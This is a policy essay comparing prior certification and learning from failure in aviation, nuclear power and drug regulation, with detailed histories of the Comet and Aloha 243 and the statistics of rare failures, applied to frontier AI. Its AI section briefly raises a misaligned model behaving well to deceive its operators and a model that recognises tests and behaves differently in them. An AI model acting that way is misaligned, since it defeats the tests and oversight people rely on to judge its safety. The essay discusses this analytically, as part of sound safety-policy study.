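# Learning from failure or certifying first: what aviation, nuclear power and drug regulation show about frontier AI

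## Two ways to make a dangerous technology safe

Commercial aviation, nuclear power and medicine can cause serious harm, and governments regulate all three. Their operators and regulators rely on two methods to keep them safe. Under prior certification, before a product or plant is used, an authority decides whether it is safe enough. Under learning by failure, people use the technology, investigate what goes wrong, and change the design or the rules.

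All three industries both certify first and learn from failure. An aviation regulator approves the design of an airliner before it carries passengers, and investigators later study crashes and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) for faults that the approval process missed. A nuclear regulator licenses a reactor before it runs, and rewrites its rules after accidents. A drug company has to present trial results before it may sell a drug, and the search for side effects continues for as long as doctors prescribe it. Asking what each method depends on is more useful than asking which is better, because a method that works for aircraft may rest on facts about aircraft that don't hold elsewhere. This now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because people who argue about how to make those models safe draw opposite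 lessons from the older industries.

### Trial and error, and trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted "trial and error" with "trial without error" in the opening chapter of *Searching for Safety* (1988). By trial without error he meant the economist David W. Pearce's proposed rule that nobody should introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. Wildavsky thought the rule defeated its own purpose. He had already explained why in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the journal *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania.

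He starts from the claim that nobody learns without error. First models of anything are unreliable, experience removes their faults, and the next generation of users benefits. If a regulator forbids the first generation, there is no experience from which to improve the second. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because there is always another hypothetical harm to rule out. Small producers can't afford it, which leaves a few large organisations that do things the same way and have already spent their spare resources on prevention. When something unexpected goes wrong, it affects all of them at once, and they have nothing in reserve to deal with it. On his account, too much prevention makes the eventual accident worse as well as wasting money.

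Wildavsky called the two capacities anticipation, which prevents harm before it happens, and resilience, the ability to overcome it afterward. He wanted a balance between them but admitted that the principles for striking it were far from obvious. He would guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came. He applied the same thinking to energy supply, where he wanted a variety of sources and would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate.

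Wildavsky allowed an exception for the most dangerous evils from early on. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) described a situation in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and end in catastrophe, and argued that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. *Searching for Safety* still agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though it holds that resilience is usually the better strategy. Someone who believes that AI could do unrecoverable damage can therefore accept nearly all of Wildavsky's reasoning and still demand certification first. The remaining disagreement is about which harms are recoverable, a factual question on which his general theory gives little help.

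### What makes a mistake cheap to correct

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, studied the closely related problem of which technologies let people correct their mistakes without losing more than they can bear. He is best known for the "dilemma of control", which he stated in 1980 and which Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen what cars would do to city air.

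Collingridge had no faith in better forecasting, so he focused on making mistakes easier to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) uses his definition, under which a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage that they can undo quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the features he used as indicators that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead time, large unit size, heavy capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied these indicators to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

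Long construction times, large units and heavy investment make mistakes harder to correct. A plant that takes ten years to build yields no operating experience for ten years, and by then its owner may have ordered several more. If the units are very large, there are few to compare, and each mistake is large. People who have already sunk money into a design also have a reason to keep defending it. A system of many small units makes it easier to change course, but it gives up the economies of scale that made the big units attractive. Collingridge also thought that competition could make correction harder, because rivals racing to perfect the same design stop looking at alternatives.

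Croy found a gap in this. Correctability costs money, and how much of it a developer should buy depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict early on. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme for monitoring air pollution. Croy's more modest advice was to make sure that at least some of the options under development are correctable. His objection seems right about how much to spend. It is weaker against the indicators themselves, since an engineer can see how big a plant is and how long it takes to build before anyone knows what harm it will do.

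In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), the political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They concluded that trial and error works well when the effects of errors are mild enough to bear and clear feedback arrives fairly soon after a policy begins.

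They expected pesticides to fail this test, but pesticides passed. Soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the blossom was over. Other lessons were still learned, but far more slowly, and persuasive evidence against DDT took some twenty-five years.

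According to Morone and Woodhouse, nuclear power regulators never relied on ordinary trial and error, because the possible consequences were unacceptable and the designs were too complex to be free of mistakes. They assumed that errors would happen and required reactors that could withstand them, with wide margins, backup systems and a containment building to hold in radioactive material. From about 1966, as reactors grew, regulators could no longer count on containment, so they shifted their efforts towards preventing the core from melting. They still learned a great deal from incidents. Three Mile Island alone led to changes in operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures. The protection built in beforehand made it possible to have an accident and learn from it.

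Their model case was research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the 1970s the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers then tested worst cases in the laboratory, and the agency relaxed its rules step by step as reassuring results came in. Reactors are hard to test this way because a meltdown can follow many courses, and even a deliberate one in a remote place would reveal only a few.

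Morone and Woodhouse's general advice is to create the conditions for trial and error where they are missing. If errors could be severe, they recommend protecting against the worst consequences first and then proceeding by trial. If feedback comes too slowly, they recommend pursuing several alternatives at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. If causes are hard to disentangle, they recommend a pilot programme that controls the other variables. Their evidence calls for a little caution because it comes from American civilian technologies up to the mid-1980s, and they attribute the good record partly to luck and partly to harms that had not yet had time to appear. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, supports their point about causes, finding that societies have managed risks better where they have identified the causal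 mechanism well, even when the technology itself is new.

### What a clean record proves

People who certify a product or defend one already in use eventually cite a run of trials without a failure. A short calculation called the rule of three shows how strongly such a run supports a claim of safety.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, and that the trials don't influence one another. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* trials in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now ask how high *p* could be before a clean run would count as a real surprise, taking a surprise to be something that happens only 5% of the time:

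(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000 (the exact solution is 0.000998). The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that. If people use the product a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a thousand failures daily. Bringing the bound down to 1 in a million takes three million trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article addressed to surgeons, recommends the rule as a guard against calling a technique safe because no patient has yet come to harm. It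 credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule needs independent trials and a constant probability of failure. Real testing easily breaks both requirements. A thousand near-copies of one test provide much less evidence than a thousand different tests, and any change to the design may change *p*, in which case the count should strictly restart from zero.

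In practice it need not always start from zero, because people usually know something before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* compares the rule with Bayesian methods, which begin from a stated estimate (the prior) and revise it as results arrive. It favours putting all the available knowledge into that estimate, and warns that a bound chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in later decisions. A manufacturer whose new engine closely resembles an old one may therefore claim some credit for the old one's record. How much credit depends on how close the resemblance is, which statistics can't determine.

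### Frontier AI and the first critical try

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values, called weights, that no engineer sets by hand. The developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and computer code, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training rewards responses that people or other models rate highly, and success at tasks with checkable results, such as programming. The finished model can converse, write software and, when the developer connects it to tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Engineers have no blueprint from which to predict what it will do in a new situation, so people mostly find out by trying it.

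Before release, developers test the model on standard sets of problems, ask testers to provoke harmful behaviour, and check for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. Many then offer it over the internet from their own machines, sometimes to a small group first, and watch how people use it. Others publish the weights, after which anyone can copy the model and nobody can recall it. Collingridge's indicators are mixed for these models. Training is capital-intensive and needs specialised data centres, which suggests correction will be hard, but a company can alter or withdraw a model on its own machines within hours.

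Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that people won't be able to keep relying on learning from failures, because at some level of capability a misaligned system (one that pursues ends its makers did not intend) could kill everyone. Researchers can learn from weaker systems before that point, but a serious mistake the first time anyone operates a system beyond it would leave nobody to correct it. He calls this the first critical try. Safety methods would then have to work in conditions where no one could have tested them, against faults that weaker systems may never have shown, such as a model behaving well in order to deceive its operators. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. If he is right, aviation's record gives little reassurance about AI, because there have always been people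 left to investigate an air crash.

Developers who release their models in stages, notably OpenAI, argue the opposite. Each model is somewhat more capable than the last, so its failures should appear while they are still small. Millions of users find faults that no laboratory would have thought to look for, the developer fixes them before the next release, and governments and businesses get time to adapt. Holding everything back for one large release would lose that experience and make the eventual jump in capability bigger. On this view, AI can become safer as aviation did, by learning from many modest failures, and the first very capable system will resemble its predecessors closely enough for their lessons to apply.

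Both sides make assumptions about AI that people can at least partly check against what made the older methods work. Later sections test four conditions.

1. Failures have to stay small enough to recover from. Learning by failure needs survivors, and institutions still able to act on what they find.
2. Investigators have to be able to find the causes of a failure, and certifiers have to be able to trust their tests. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it would spoil the evidence for both.
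3. Safeguards have to fail independently. If two safeguards each miss 1 attack in 100, together they miss 1 in 10,000 when their failures are unrelated, but as many as 1 in 100 when the same trick defeats both.
4. Designs have to stay stable for long enough. Service experience, the record of how a system has performed in real use, says little about a successor that works differently.

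## How aviation learns from crashes and near misses

After an airliner crashes, a lesson passes through several organisations before it leads to changes in other aircraft, and only some of those organisations can compel anyone to act. Investigators begin with the wreckage and the two flight recorders. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, usually for the last 25 hours of flight, and the other stores the sound in the cockpit. Often nobody aboard has survived, so the recorders may be the only source of information from inside the aircraft.

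Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the rules for crash investigations. The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that investigators under ICAO's rules aim to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, not to assign blame or liability. A mechanic who expects a lawsuit has reason to keep quiet about a skipped inspection. Prosecutors and courts can still run their own inquiries, but American law bars the use of the investigators' report in lawsuits for damages.

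In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and issues safety recommendations, but it can't order changes. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has 90 days to reply to a recommendation and may refuse it. Because the NTSB doesn't write the rules, it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. Manufacturers can advise airlines to make changes by sending them service bulletins, but only the FAA can turn that advice into an airworthiness directive, which operators must legally follow to keep flying the affected aircraft. Regulators abroad usually adopt the directives of the country that designed the aircraft, so finding a fault in one wreck can lead to changes in every aircraft of that type worldwide.

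### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners then. To keep people comfortable, its cabin had to be held at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the outside pressure, a difference about 50 percent greater than in other cabins. On 10 January 1954, a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up near the island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. It had no flight recorder, and the last message another crew heard from it stopped in mid-sentence.

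The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services and set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the British government on certifying aircraft. The committee had little wreckage to examine, so it listed possible causes and modified the aircraft to guard against each one. Lord Brabazon, the Board's chairman, told the minister that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also worried about metal fatigue, but mainly in the wings. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads that the metal could easily bear once. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate. Boeing's 737 MAX later followed the same pattern, with a second crash five months after the first.

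The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, now took over, and its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin. His engineers put a used Comet in a tank, filled the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of a flight. Then they released the pressure and repeated the process, while other equipment bent the wings as gusts would. If they had used air, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so a failure in the tank was mild enough to study and repair.

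The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin split, starting at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae from the water had stained part of the broken edge, so a crack must have been open there for several pressurisation cycles before the cabin split. De Havilland had expected the cabin to last 10,000 flights.

A failure in a tank could show only that fatigue was possible. To find out what had happened at Elba, Hall's staff worked out that pieces of a bursting cabin would have landed further back along the flight path, and had the seabed there trawled. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows for the direction-finding aerials. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents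 to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) that the cabin first broke near the rear aerial window, probably at the edge of a bolt hole by the window's right rear corner, where experts had found signs of fatigue.

According to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the Elba failure began in the roof, the tank failure began at an escape hatch, and nobody ever found where the Naples aircraft broke first. The consultancy therefore lists as a misconception the popular explanation that the Comets crashed because of their square passenger windows. That explanation does have the mechanism roughly right. Stress in a stretched sheet of metal concentrates at the tight corners of any opening, and when engineers later pressurised another Comet fuselage thousands of times, cracks appeared at the corners of nine windows.

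### Why the earlier tests misled the designers

British rules required De Havilland to test the cabin at one and a third times its working pressure, and the company tested it at double. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin undamaged by double pressure would never fail from fatigue at normal pressure. In 1953, as opinion about fatigue began to shift, the company repeatedly pressurised the front section of a cabin, bringing its total to about 18,000 cycles before a crack at a window corner ended the test. That seemed ample for an aircraft with a planned life of 10,000 cycles, and the result was the main reason nobody suspected the cabin after the Elba crash.

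But the engineers had already used the same section for the double-pressure tests, which had changed the metal. Double pressure permanently stretched the small areas of highest stress by the window corners, while the metal around them stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched areas. Each later pressurisation first had to undo that squeeze, so the stress at the corners peaked lower than before and cracks took much longer to form. The aircraft that airlines flew had never undergone the double-pressure test, so they lacked this accidental protection. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* identifies the reuse of the section as the significant misstep.

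The same effect settled an argument at the inquiry. Hall's engineers used gauges on the tank aircraft to estimate a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the window's edge in normal flight. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over two or three inches of skin. The company objected that the test section had survived double pressure, which by Hall's figure would have meant a stress of 86,000, when the alloy broke at about 65,000. The section had survived because the metal at the edge yielded and passed some of its load to the metal next to it.

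The company's test had other weaknesses. A stiff bulkhead closed the open end of the test section, close enough to the windows to alter the stresses around them. The company had also tested only one specimen, so its 18,000 cycles gave a single observation of fatigue life, and nominally identical structures at high stress could differ in life by a factor of at least nine. Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, doubted that fatigue explained the crashes. He took the tank aircraft's 3,060 cycles as a fair average and thought it unlikely that two others would fail as early as the Elba and Naples aircraft, which had made 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Hall's colleague P. B. Walker replied that the three lives differed by a factor of just over three, which was unsurprising given the known scatter. Tye could suggest no other cause, and Cohen accepted fatigue as the explanation.

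Cohen's terms of reference included deciding who was responsible, whereas a modern inquiry leaves blame aside. He cleared de Havilland because its engineers had followed what was then good practice. In 1956 British regulators began to require a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. De Havilland shared what it had learned from the crashes with other manufacturers, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. By then Boeing's 707 was about to start flying the Atlantic route, and de Havilland had lost its lead.

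Investigators found the cause because the Navy and local boats recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft by weight, and because they had intact aircraft of the same design to test. Ten weeks of inspection and informed guesswork after the first crash had led to many modifications but had not identified the cause.

### Aloha 243 and reasonable false beliefs

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant fell to her death. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people on board survived. Boeing had built the aircraft in 1969. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-297 N73711, Thursday 28 April 1988*, it had made 89,680 flights, most of them short hops, and each flight had pressurised the cabin once.

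Boeing had designed the 737 so that a tear would stay small. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. Boeing's engineers tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised fuselage. They also pressurised a half-section 150,000 times, twice the planned life, without major cracking. They expected any crack to grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it long before it reached 40 inches.

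In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist Downer (2010) explains what Boeing's engineers had missed. On early 737s, the glue between overlapping sheets of skin sometimes failed. Salt water crept into the gap, corroded the metal and put extra load on the rivets, and tiny cracks started at many rivet holes in the same row. These cracks, each almost too small to see, soon joined into a single crack more than 40 inches long that ran past the tear straps. Boeing's test fuselage had been new, dry and properly glued, so it could not have failed like this however many times the engineers pressurised it.

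Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a false technical belief that people had good reasons to hold. He argues that some false beliefs will survive all reasonable testing and come to light only in service, because engineers have to leave things out of a test and use the theory being tested to decide what to leave out. He contrasts these accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several trivial faults happen to combine. Engineers learn little from a normal accident because the same combination is unlikely to recur. They can learn more from an epistemic accident because the false belief is built into every aircraft of the type. The same failure will recur until somebody identifies the belief, which can then be corrected for the whole fleet. Downer expects more epistemic accidents where designs are more novel.

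The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. The board also criticises the FAA. Boeing had already proposed in a service bulletin that airlines inspect all the overlapping joints, but the FAA's 1987 directive required only some of those inspections. One board member dissented from the emphasis on the airline because he held the whole industry responsible for neglecting its ageing aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

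This weakens Downer's claim that nobody could have avoided the accident, but his explanation of its size holds up. Inspectors were bound to miss some cracks, and the tear straps were meant to limit the damage from a missed crack to one panel. People who trusted the straps had less reason to insist on inspecting every joint.

Before the final report came out, the FAA ordered airlines to replace 7,200 rivets in each of the 291 oldest 737s within three years, a total of about 2.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Orders New Rivets in Boeing 737s*. Airlines could not fly an aircraft above 26,000 feet until they had checked its rivet holes electronically. The limit reduced the load on the skin, although Aloha's aircraft had failed at 24,000 feet. In July 1989 the NTSB (1989) sent three recommendations to Aloha's president. Downer wrote in 2010 that no similar accident had happened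 since. The following year, a manufacturing mistake led to a tear about five feet long along a joint in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737. Everyone survived, and the FAA ordered new inspections within days.

### Reports of near misses

Learning from crashes often means learning after people have died, and crashes have become too rare to reveal most hazards. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misread an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no channel carried the warning to TWA's.

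The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may phone for details. They then remove names and other identifying facts before anyone outside sees the report. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The rest goes into a public database.

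Pilots who make honest mistakes have a selfish reason to report them promptly, because the FAA protects people who file reports in two ways. It may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. And if the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will record the violation but waive the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or a lack of the competence that the licence requires.

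NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year. They contain information that wreckage can't, because the people involved are alive and can explain why a wrong action seemed right at the time, for example because two flights had similar call signs or a chart was easy to misread. They can also describe what prevented a crash, which a crash investigator never sees. When hundreds of crews report the same hazard at one airport, the authorities can remove it before anyone dies there.

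The reports can't show how often a hazard occurs, because people choose whether to file them. A rise in reports about one hazard may mean only that pilots have started talking about it, and NASA warns users of the database not to treat its counts as frequencies. Reports also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and no pilot could have reported the cracks in the Comet's roof.

### How far the accident rate has fallen

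The Comet's record suggests how dangerous early jet travel was. By April 1954, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours and three had broken up in the air. The first broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta in 1953, and an Indian court blamed the weather. If Comet flights were on average as long as those of the Elba aircraft, there had been fewer than 9,000 of them, which means more than 300 break-ups per million flights. The insurer Allianz put the American rate at about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, soon after airlines there began flying jets, and at less than 2 ten years later. Worldwide, the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or 0.17 per million. It had counted only one the year before, so single-year figures can vary widely.

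Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, avoids that problem by measuring the risk to each passenger over longer periods. He puts the worldwide chance of dying on a flight at 1 in 350,000 for 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million for 2018–2022, which is about 39 times lower.

Investigation doesn't explain all of this improvement. Airlines bought jets for their speed and running costs, but jet engines also failed far less often than piston engines and let aircraft fly above much of the weather. Jets probably account for a large part of the improvement up to about 1970. The major airlines had mostly switched by then, so jets explain little of the 39-fold fall that Barnett reports.

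In the later decades, the effect of investigations on safety is hard to separate from that of better navigation and training, because investigators often prompted the improvements in both. After the TWA crash in Virginia, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 1978 a United crew at Portland, Oregon, ran out of fuel while dealing with a landing-gear problem, although the flight engineer had seen the fuel running low. The NTSB recommended training crews to speak up and captains to listen, and airlines around the world now teach this. Satellite navigation and better simulators would have arrived without any crash. No one can reliably calculate each cause's share of the improvement, but a good share of the equipment and training that made flying safer after 1970 went into service because investigators had shown which accidents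 it would prevent.

Aviation can learn from failures more easily because airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical jets. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that this makes it possible to measure the jets' reliability in service. It is also why a rivet order written for one 737 made sense for 290 others.

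## How aviation certifies a failure rate too low to test

A regulator has to decide whether a new airliner may carry passengers before it has any service record. The regulator does this through type certification, which means it approves the design and afterwards checks only that each aircraft matches that design. The manufacturer and the regulator (for Boeing, the FAA) first agree which rules apply and what evidence would show that the design meets them. The manufacturer's engineers then spend several years on analyses, bench tests and test flights, and the regulator issues a certificate once it accepts the results.

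For systems such as flight controls, hydraulics and electronics, the central rule is that the worse a failure would be, the rarer it must be. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with that rule, a failure that significantly reduces safety margins may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a small number of people about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion hours. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. Structures are covered by separate rules on fatigue and damage, so the one-in-a-billion limit would not have applied to the cabins of the Comet or the Aloha 737.

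The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. In the 1960s British regulators reckoned that airliners had a severe accident about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems together to cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every possible catastrophic failure and adding up the results looked impractical, so they assumed, without counting them, that there were at most a hundred and allowed each an equal share, or one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service.

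In practice, the target means that the failure should never occur in a fleet. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 100,000 hours, they fly 500 million hours in total, and a failure that happens once in a billion hours would probably not occur.

### Testing parts and multiplying

A billion-hour test would take about 114,000 years, and even with no failures it would be too short to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours. By the rule of three, that takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need about 342 years.

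Engineers get around this by testing parts and multiplying the results. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to work out how to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. Suppose that a system has two parts, either of which can do the whole job, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

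0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. Showing that one part meets its figure takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten copies can complete in about four months. Testing the pair directly to 1 in 100 million would take the same ten test rigs more than 3,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if nothing can disable both parts together, as volcanic ash did to all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982. Both parts must also be working to begin with. A backup can break while idle, and nobody will know until the main part fails, so the FAA wants manufacturers to limit how long a hidden failure can last. If a backup fails on average once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it is broken at any given moment stays below 1 in 1,000. If the main part fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is then below one in a billion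 per hour.

A backup also needs a mechanism to detect that the main part has failed and switch over. Engineers can't keep adding backups for that mechanism, since each would need one of its own. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the FAA, which concluded that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly".

Pilot error is the other gap in the calculation. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate its probability. If pilots should be able to recognise a failure, and the response wouldn't overload them, the manufacturer may assume they will carry it out, which in effect sets their failure rate for that task at zero.

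### Why software needs a different method

Multiplying failure rates doesn't work for software. Hardware fails partly at random, as components wear out or break, but a program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs will normally do the same thing every time. If it contains a mistake, two identical copies will fail together. Engineers can't test every case either, because a complex program has too many possible states.

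Regulators instead judge how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, based on how much harm a malfunction could do. At the strictest level, engineers must meet 71 objectives. They must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

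They also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program lowers the aircraft's nose only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and a sensor shows a steep angle. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can show that each condition matters. Twenty conditions have more than a million combinations, but as few as 21 tests can be enough.

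None of this produces a failure rate, so the case for DO-178C rests on its record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under the standard. That record is impressive, but it covers only one kind of error, because the standard mainly ensures that code does what its requirements specify. If engineers write a dangerous requirement, a well-built program will carry it out reliably.

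### The aviation paradox

Downer argues that nobody should be able to predict failure rates this low. Tests can miss something that matters in real flight, as Boeing's did before the Aloha accident. For a system that may fail once in 10,000 hours, engineers need to think of the circumstances that arise about that often. For each tenfold improvement, they must anticipate circumstances ten times rarer, which are harder to foresee. Even a test as direct as firing birds into a running engine leads to arguments over the species, number and speed of the birds. Testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. At one in a billion, a small error in any of these judgements could be larger than the failure rate the engineers are trying to establish.

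Yet jetliners have turned out about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

The service record can test the total allowance for an aircraft type's systems, one catastrophe in 10 million hours, but it can't show that each failure on the list meets its own target. At roughly two hours a flight, the 40.6 million flights of 2024 come to about 80 million hours. At that pace, the world's airlines would need about 37 years to fly three billion hours, and any one type of aircraft would need far longer.

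Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that regulators rely less on tests and calculations than they appear to. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old. He attributes their success to service experience, design stability (keeping new designs close enough to old ones for the old record to apply) and repeated correction after failures.

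Service experience is useful for prediction only if designs are stable. Correcting faults, which lowers the crash rate, requires both service experience and stable designs. It takes millions of flights to reveal the rare faults that tests missed, and most of the resulting lessons are as specific as the one about the Aloha 737's rivets. If the next design does away with those rivets, the lesson no longer applies. Prediction doesn't require correction. If manufacturers kept building the same mediocre aircraft and fixed nothing, regulators could still forecast its crash rate quite accurately.

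Manufacturers have forgone fuel savings to keep designs stable. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised lighter aircraft that would burn less fuel, but Downer notes that manufacturers left them to the military for decades before putting them in airliners. The FAA's guidance also supports him, because it lets manufacturers cite satisfactory service experience with a similar system if they list the differences and explain why the record still applies. This may be enough for simple, conventional systems, even where a failure would be catastrophic. The FAA is fairly open about this reliance on past aircraft, although Downer presents it as something that official accounts conceal.

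It is harder to decide what counts as stable. Downer acknowledges that other researchers found many engineers who regarded the move to composites as radical. He replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. He may be right, but the finding also shows that people who know the aircraft well can disagree about whether the record of older designs applies to a new one.

### How much Concorde proves

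Concorde is Downer's main example of an airliner that broke with earlier designs. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as today's airliners, and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They had one fatal crash in 27 years, but Downer puts their total flights at about 50,000, which makes the rate 20 fatal crashes per million flights. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators were wrong to approve it.

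A single crash is thin evidence for a rate. Let λ be the number of crashes to expect in 50,000 flights. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of λ at which even one crash would be a surprise, with a probability of only 2.5%:

1 − *e*^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025

The upper end is the value at which having as few as one crash would be equally surprising:

*e*^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

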